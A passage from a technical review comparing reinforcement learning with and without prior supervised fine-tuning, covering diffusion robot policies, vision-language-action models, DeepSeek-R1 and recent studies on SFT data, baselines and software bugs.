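where k now counts the corrections that came after it and γ is a discount for noisy early corrections. With γ = 0.9, a correction nine steps before the end gets 39% of the advantage. The critic sees only the state of the robot and its surroundings, not the half-finished motion, which proved important on hard tasks.

This method, DPPO, usually trains only the last corrections, for example 10 out of 20, and keeps the earlier ones as cloning trained them. It also prevents the noise level σ from becoming too small. Diffusion models normally reduce σ to about 0.0001 by the end, which would let PPO explore almost nothing and make its gradients very large, since they scale with 1/σ.

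Ren and colleagues compared DPPO with other ways of improving a cloned diffusion policy, most of which train a Q-function. DPPO performed best on four simulated manipulation tasks that gave a reward only for completion. Its lead was largest on Transport, where two arms must work together. On simpler walking tasks with frequent rewards, some of the other methods were competitive. Methods that keep the demonstrations in their training data needed far fewer samples than DPPO on a running task, but on two of the manipulation tasks they either failed to learn or levelled off below it. The team stopped training those methods at one million samples, but they had stopped improving by then.

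The comparison with ordinary Gaussian policies is more informative about the cloned start, because PPO trained both. With exact positions as input, DPPO exceeded 90% success on Transport. With camera images, the Gaussian clone started at 0% and stayed there, while DPPO learned the task. On furniture assembly, with only 50 demonstrations, the Gaussian policy fell to 0% in most of the settings with more varied starting positions, while DPPO improved in all of them.

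One reason seems to be that the two policies explore in different places. A Gaussian policy adds noise to a finished motion, which can take it somewhere no demonstrator would go. A diffusion policy also adds noise, but its later corrections pull the motion back towards the demonstrations. In a small test with obstacles, DPPO's first attempts spread widely around the demonstrated routes, while the Gaussian policy's were more haphazard. DPPO had no such advantage when both kinds of policy learned walking tasks from random weights, which fits this explanation.

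After PPO in simulation, the Gaussian policy attached a table leg in 88% of attempts, but on a real arm its motions were jerky and it failed every time. DPPO succeeded in 16 of 20 real attempts. Adding a cloning loss to the Gaussian policy's training kept its motions smooth but limited its learning, with success rising from 0 to 50% on the real arm and falling from 88% to 53% in simulation.

Staying near the demonstrations is a disadvantage if they are poor. DPPO couldn't reach near-perfect scores on kitchen tasks with incomplete demonstrations, and it did slightly worse than the Gaussian policy on one lamp-assembly task, where the team suspects that wilder exploration would have helped. Later work changes parts of the method. *D2PPO* (2025), for example, still applies PPO to the corrections but adds a loss that spreads out the network's internal representations.

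### Vision-language-action models

The largest robot policies are now vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output motions. They start from a network pretrained on images and text, and usually on recordings from many robots, rather than from random weights. The question is how much they need to imitate the particular task before reinforcement learning.

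Skipping supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before reinforcement learning may hurt performance. *Toward Ambulatory Vision* (2025) trains a similar model to choose where to move a camera. Reinforcement learning without SFT was less stable and usually scored lower than SFT alone, while SFT followed by reinforcement learning scored best.

Standard recipes begin with hundreds of demonstrations. *dVLA-RL* (2026) uses 500 for each group of tasks in one benchmark and 1,000 for each task in another. The amounts match those in SimpleVLA-RL, an earlier method that uses GRPO, according to *A Survey on Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025).

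Extra passes over the same demonstrations can hurt performance even before reinforcement learning begins. For a household robot in *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026), a second epoch of SFT lowered the score on one set of tasks from 30.4% to 28.6%. Reinforcement learning started from the one-epoch checkpoint and raised the score on every set, including from 36.9% to 56.9% on the tasks with the most interaction.

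Whether a longer-trained start changes the final behaviour is clearer from an experiment with PPO. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) had found PPO better than GRPO and DPO for this kind of model, using a brief warm-up on demonstrations. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* took the same warmed-up model and tested what further imitation adds. One run started PPO from a model that had been through another 7,500 steps of SFT. Two others started from the warmed-up model and used imitation only as a constraint, which faded to nothing by step 300,000. These are the success rates in familiar scenes and under three kinds of change:

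| Training | Familiar | New actions | New language | New visuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| PPO, 1 million steps | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| SFT, then PPO, 1 million steps | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| PPO with KL penalty, 1 million steps | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| PPO with cloning loss, 1 million steps | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| PPO, 2 million steps | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

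The SFT start helped in familiar scenes. But when the task called for different actions, it scored 16 points lower than PPO without the extra SFT, and a million steps of PPO had raised its score by only 5 points. This looks very much like a trap, and testing only in familiar scenes would not have revealed it. The paper suggests that the small set of trained weights becomes harder to adapt after fitting the demonstrations closely. Low entropy could also be the cause, and the SFT start might have caught up if PPO had run for more than a million steps.

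The same demonstrations helped much more as a temporary constraint. With the KL penalty, PPO roughly matched in one million steps what plain PPO achieved in two million, so imitation sped up training here but hardly changed the final score. Most results average only two training runs, but the gap in the column for new actions is too large to dismiss.

A constraint may need to last longer when a policy is trained in one environment and used in another. *Where Success Breaks* (2026) fine-tunes a vision-language-action model in a simulated copy of a real workspace, with an imitation term that keeps it close to real demonstrations. Removing this term lowered success by 10–13%, because the policy forgot what it had learned from the real robot. Success was highest when the term had a moderate weight and fell slightly at higher weights.

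The demonstrations in the constraint don't all have to come from people. In *VLA Model Post-Training via Action-Chunked PPO and Self Behavior Cloning*, ordinary PPO was so unstable that it collapsed on about half the tasks. The proposed method kept cloning from a buffer of ten demonstrations, to which it added the policy's own successes. It averaged 0.93, compared with 0.89 for SFT on a hundred demonstrations, and finished the tasks in fewer steps than models trained by SFT alone.

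## Language models with and without supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning

Pretraining gives language models a head start, but the results of RL without SFT still vary widely. PPO without SFT failed outright on a chat model and on a card game, yet DeepSeek used GRPO without SFT to build one of the strongest reasoning models of early 2025. The results depend heavily on how often the base model writes answers that the reward function scores as good.

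### Base models that don't answer in a usable form

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues ran an early test of PPO without SFT. They normally started PPO from a 7-billion-parameter model that had been through two epochs of SFT on a million instructions. When they skipped SFT, the model's ability to write coherent text deteriorated badly during PPO, and its answers earned less reward than the SFT model's. They concluded that SFT is indispensable for this kind of training.

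A base model continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. The reward came from a network trained to rank pairs of chat answers, which had little basis for scoring text that isn't an answer. That probably explains the failure, but the conclusion is too broad, because the test used one small model, a learned reward and a PPO recipe that the team had developed for models with SFT. ByteDance's VAPO later took a base model to 60% on AIME 2024 using PPO without SFT, with a program checking the answers.

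But a checking program doesn't always help. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, used PPO to train Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on a card game. The model sees four cards and must combine their values into a formula that equals 24, such as 6 × 4 × (3 − 2) for 2, 3, 4 and 6. It has to write the formula in a fixed layout so the checker can find it.

Without SFT, none of the runs improved. In one example, the base model began writing a Python program to search through all possible formulas and ran out of space before finishing. The checker found no formula and rejected the answer, so PPO had no success to learn from. SFT taught the model the expected answer format, and PPO could then improve its play.

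Chu and colleagues found that continuing SFT from an SFT checkpoint made a model worse at handling changed rules, while PPO from the same checkpoint made it better. In a card game, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. PPO raised success under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while further SFT lowered it to 3.4%. The gap was much larger in a navigation task described in text, where the model trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". PPO raised the share of correct steps from 80.8% to 91.8%, while further SFT lowered it to 1.3%.

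They also ran PPO on a version of the navigation task with street images, starting from a checkpoint that SFT had badly overfitted. That checkpoint got fewer than 1% of steps right under the new rule, and PPO didn't fix this. The model kept following the training rule regardless of the rule in the prompt.

This may not show that the policy was unable to change. In the paper's other experiments, PPO trained the model only under the original rule. If it did so here too, compass directions kept earning full reward, and nothing penalised the model for ignoring its instructions. Mixing both rules during PPO would be a fairer test of whether the policy could still change.

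### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known success of direct RL. DeepSeek trained a 671-billion-parameter base model with GRPO, rewarding correct answers and a simple layout that separated reasoning from the answer. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Chu and colleagues see no conflict with their own result, because their base model was much worse at following instructions than DeepSeek's.

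However, R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and often mixed English with Chinese. For the model it released as R1, DeepSeek therefore began with SFT on a few thousand long, readable solutions, which it called cold-start data. DeepSeek's paper gives scores after each stage:

| Training so far | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero: direct RL | 77.9 | 50.0 |
| Cold-start SFT | 59.0 | 57.5 |
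| Cold-start SFT, then RL | 74.0 | 63.5 |
| New SFT on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| R1: further RL | 79.8 | 65.9 |

The third row is the closest comparison with direct RL. The cold start made the model slightly worse at competition maths and much better at programming, so it affected more than readability. But even this comparison doesn't isolate the cold start, because DeepSeek also added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered accuracy in its tests.

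R1 differs from R1-Zero in much more than the cold start. DeepSeek used the improved model to generate most of the 800,000 examples, fine-tuned the original base model on them, and finished with RL that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. R1's final lead over R1-Zero on AIME is 1.9 points, or about half a problem out of 30. Some of the cold-start solutions were R1-Zero answers that people had cleaned up, so R1's SFT depended partly on an earlier run of direct RL.

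### Teaching habits with wrong solutions

A base model can write readable answers and still lack the behaviour that reinforcement learning needs. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two base models of similar size with PPO for 250 steps on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player must reach a target using each of the given numbers. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both started with low scores, but Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% and Llama-3.2-3B only about 30%.

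Qwen often checked its results and abandoned approaches that weren't working, while Llama rarely did either. The difference matters because a single guess at a Countdown puzzle usually fails. If each guess has a 10% chance of being right, a model that stops after one solves 10% of puzzles, and a model that checks each guess correctly and tries up to eight independent ones solves 57%. PPO can make checking and retrying more common, but only if they sometimes appear in successful answers.

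To test the idea, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display particular habits. After this small amount of SFT, PPO brought Llama up to Qwen's level or beyond. Llama did just as well when every solution in the SFT data reached a wrong answer. Two control datasets, one with no reasoning and one with meaningless filler of the same length as the real solutions, left Llama at around 30–35%, so longer answers alone didn't help. Training Qwen on empty reasoning was harmful because it stopped Qwen from using the good habits it already had.

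When the SFT data contained four habits, PPO strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. In this game, SFT only had to make useful behaviour available, and PPO's reward then determined which habits the model kept.

The wrong solutions probably worked because Countdown needs little knowledge beyond basic arithmetic. Llama could already add and multiply, so the errors did little harm. Wrong solutions to chemistry problems would probably not work as well, because the model may have to learn the facts from the demonstrations.

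Continued pretraining also taught the habits. Gandhi and colleagues selected maths text that contained them, had Qwen-2.5-32B rewrite it as questions, thoughts and answers, and continued Llama's pretraining on the resulting 8.3 million tokens. PPO then raised Llama to about Qwen's level. A control model trained on similarly rewritten text with few of these habits improved much less.

### Direct RL at different stages of pretraining

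In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) studied how much pretraining a model needs before RL can work without SFT. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saving checkpoints during training. From each checkpoint, they ran direct RL, SFT alone, and SFT followed by RL, training every run until it stopped improving. For RL, they used GRPO with 32 answers per question. The SFT data normally contained one solution to each question.

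After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, direct RL raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens onwards, it beat SFT alone on pass@1 and matched SFT followed by RL. Ten billion tokens is about half the pretraining that a common rule of thumb recommends for a model of this size. But a fifth of the pretraining text was high-quality maths, so a model trained on ordinary web pages would probably need more.

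The early successes were also unreliable. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some random seeds failed, and the main results show the runs that worked. Bansal and colleagues compare a good and a bad run from the 4-billion-token checkpoint whose training rewards looked almost the same. On held-out questions, the bad run earned a reward of only 10%, for using the right format. Its pass@1 on GSM8K barely improved, and its pass@32 fell. The problem disappeared by 10 billion tokens.

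#### Did SFT narrow the model?

Direct RL raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When RL followed SFT, pass@1 also rose, but pass@32 fell slightly. Bansal and colleagues infer that RL can teach a model new ways of solving problems, and that the narrowing other researchers have seen comes from the preceding SFT.

The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the two runs had very different starting points for RL. SFT had already raised pass@32 a great deal, and the later fall was from that higher level. From 10 billion tokens onwards, both recipes finished with about the same pass@32. The base model also couldn't reliably answer questions without eight worked examples in its prompt, so some of what direct RL added may have been the ability to produce a complete answer in the right form, which SFT gives a model before RL begins.

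A better argument for direct RL is that it does less harm to other abilities. SFT lowered the average score on six benchmarks unrelated to maths by 4 to 8 points, whereas direct RL barely changed it.

#### Harder problems

Direct RL did less well on MATH, which contains competition problems. It improved the base model but stayed behind SFT followed by RL throughout pretraining. A model with 4 billion parameters scored higher overall but gained no more from RL than the smaller one did.

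Adding 10 billion tokens of maths and reasoning text to the smaller model's pretraining improved direct RL enough to match SFT alone. Direct RL also came closer to SFT followed by RL, but still did worse. More than a billion of the added tokens were worked solutions to MATH-style problems, so the model was still learning from demonstrations, only earlier. This fits the coverage theory, in which it doesn't matter which stage makes good answers likely enough to sample.

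In a separate test, Bansal and colleagues used questions that a model had answered correctly in at most 8 of 64 attempts. Sampling 64 answers per question during GRPO led to similar final accuracy as sampling 5, but took more computation.

#### Averaging the two kinds of update

Bansal and colleagues also tried running SFT and RL side by side. At every step, one optimiser calculates an update from a batch of the model's own answers, and another calculates one from a batch of written solutions. The model then moves by the average:

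new weights = old weights + ½ (RL update + SFT update)

Each optimiser keeps its own record of recent gradients, so that the objective with larger gradients doesn't affect the step size of the other.

Among recipes with one solution per question, this recipe had the best pass@32 at every checkpoint, and it preserved the model's other abilities about as well as direct RL. However, its pass@1 was lower than that of direct RL or SFT, so the results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that it is the best across metrics. It may suit someone who can sample many answers and check them, but it's a poor choice for a model that gets one try. The experiments used only equal weights, so a different balance might do better.

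### Several solutions to the same problem

The Harvard results changed when the SFT data contained all the available solutions, about 23 per question. SFT followed by RL now had the best pass@1 on GSM8K, but SFT alone had the best pass@8 and pass@32, ahead of both direct RL and SFT followed by RL. Training on many solutions to each problem evidently teaches a model alternatives that it doesn't find through RL. The larger dataset also contained many more examples, so variety may not fully explain the change.

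Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter*, tried to isolate variety. Their method, EquivAug, turns a solution into algebra, rewrites it with rules such as a(b + c) = ab + ac, checks the result, and has a language model put it back into words. They compared it with three other sources of SFT data: the original solutions, correct solutions sampled from a fine-tuned model, and paraphrases by a stronger model. GRPO followed in every case. These are the GSM8K scores after SFT and after GRPO:

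| SFT data | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original solutions | 55.9 → 76.9 | 63.6 → 83.0 | 62.1 → 72.5 |
| Sampled solutions | 55.7 → 74.4 | 67.6 → 80.7 | 66.4 → 71.9 |
| Paraphrases | 62.3 → 74.5 | 75.3 → 82.9 | 72.2 → 75.2 |
| EquivAug | 61.7 → 77.0 | 73.4 → 83.1 | 67.8 → 76.4 |

EquivAug ended with the highest score on all three models, even though paraphrases had scored best after SFT. On the two Qwen models, its lead over the original solutions is less than 0.1 points, or about one test question. Another experiment in the paper appears to repeat the Qwen2.5-1.5B setting and gives 75.1 instead of 77.0, so a lead this small is not meaningful. The gain of almost four points on Llama is more convincing.

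EquivAug also came first on FOLIO, a set of logic problems, with a lead of 2.7 points on Qwen2.5-3B and 0.4 on the other two models. FOLIO's original solutions contained only a label (true, false or uncertain), so the comparison with them partly measures the benefit of including any reasoning at all.

Liu and colleagues report an average rank correlation of 0.77 between the variety of a model's reasoning after SFT and its accuracy after GRPO, but each ranking contains only four methods, so the figure is rather fragile. Accuracy was highest with at most five rewritten solutions per problem. With twenty, it fell to 73.1, and the measured variety fell too. Rearranging the algebra produces only a limited number of different ways to think about a school maths problem, whereas the Harvard model's 23 solutions probably differed in more useful ways.

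### Software errors that made SFT look worse

Comparisons of this kind are fair only if the SFT works properly. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) found that it probably didn't in many recent papers that proposed mixing SFT and RL in one stage and reported that this beat doing them in sequence. Two errors in widely used training software had weakened those papers' baseline SFT models.

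The more serious error was in DeepSpeed, a library that helps large models fit into memory. To save memory, it can process a batch in small pieces and add up their gradients before updating the model. When the optimiser ran on the computer's main processor, it received only the gradient from the first piece. If the batch had eight pieces, the model learned from only an eighth of the data. Training did not crash, and the loss still fell.

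The smaller error was in how some programs averaged the loss. Suppose one piece of a batch has 100 tokens with an average loss of 1, and another has 900 tokens with an average loss of 2. The correct average over all tokens is 1.9. The faulty code would average the two averages and get 1.5. This method gives each token in the short piece nine times as much influence as each token in the long piece.

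Limozin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same 46,000 solutions with each error present or corrected:

| SFT software | Average score |
|---|---|
| Both errors | 48.3 |
| Loss corrected | 49.1 |
| Optimiser corrected | 53.4 |
| Both corrected | 54.0 |
| Separate program without DeepSpeed | 53.8 |

The model averaged 57.0 on six maths benchmarks after correct SFT followed by 500 steps of GRPO. The best reported average for a mixed method was 53.2, and SFT alone scored 52.2. Even 50 steps of GRPO after SFT beat the mixed methods. On three benchmarks outside maths, however, one mixed method scored higher than SFT followed by GRPO, at 62.5 against 59.9.

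Poor settings could lower scores as much as the software did. One of the earlier papers used a learning rate ten times lower and a larger batch for its SFT baseline. When those settings were reproduced, the baseline scored 48.3, compared with 53.8 under better settings.

The gap was far larger on Llama-3.1-8B, whose pretraining included much less maths. SFT followed by GRPO averaged 43.7, compared with 21.5 reported for the best mixed method. After SFT, the model began GRPO with a training reward of about 60%, whereas the mixed methods began near zero and improved slowly. The earlier papers had used a simpler prompt for Llama because it seemed unable to follow the full one. With working SFT, it followed the full prompt without difficulty.

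These results show how easily a broken baseline can make SFT look unhelpful, but they don't show that SFT is necessary, because none of the rival methods was direct RL. Bansal and colleagues did their SFT with verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed, so the optimiser error can't explain why direct RL did so well in their study.

### Large SFT datasets

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training*, did include direct RL. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with up to 889,000 maths solutions, far more than most studies of this question use, and compared direct RL, SFT alone, mixed methods, and SFT followed by GRPO or DAPO. They then fitted a curve to each run and used it to estimate where training would level off:

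P(x) = P₀ + (A − P₀) / (1 + (x/C)⁻ᴮ)

Here x is the amount of computation used, P₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. C is the amount at which the score is halfway from P₀ to A, and B sets how steep the curve is.

SFT followed by RL had the highest estimated ceiling. Direct RL improved quickly and then levelled off, while SFT slightly lowered the score before raising it. Larger SFT datasets raised the ceiling after RL, and harder problems raised it further. This contradicts the popular idea that a thousand carefully chosen solutions are enough, at least when RL follows. Ding and colleagues recommend starting RL once the loss on held-out solutions has stopped falling or has just begun to rise. The score after SFT is a less reliable guide, and *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* also warns that the model that is better after SFT can be worse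 after RL.

The ceilings are extrapolations, so they are only reliable if the fitted curve continues to hold. DeepSeek's models wrote the solutions used for SFT, so the model with SFT could copy the reasoning of a much stronger model, while direct RL had only the final answers. The comparison is fair for a team that can obtain such solutions, but less informative for a laboratory whose own model is already the strongest available.

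### Open recipes in 2026

Developers of open reasoning models in 2026 usually use SFT followed by RL. Limozin et al. and Bansal et al. both describe this sequence as standard, and Ding et al. say the developers of GLM and DeepSeek use it. The RL stage typically uses GRPO or a close relative instead of PPO. Some teams add a DPO stage in between, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3. The institute also released versions of Olmo 3 trained with direct RL, mainly as a starting point for research.

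Direct RL still contributes to these recipes, because many of the SFT solutions come from models that reinforcement learning has already improved. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the 46,000 solutions that Limozin and colleagues used, and R1 had learned partly from R1-Zero. A smaller model that imitates such solutions picks up habits like checking its work without having to discover them through its own RL.

Open recipes differ much more in how much SFT they use than in whether they use it. DeepSeek used only thousands of examples for its cold start but added 800,000 more later. Olmo 3's reasoning models also had a heavy SFT stage, while Meta chose a light one for Llama 4.
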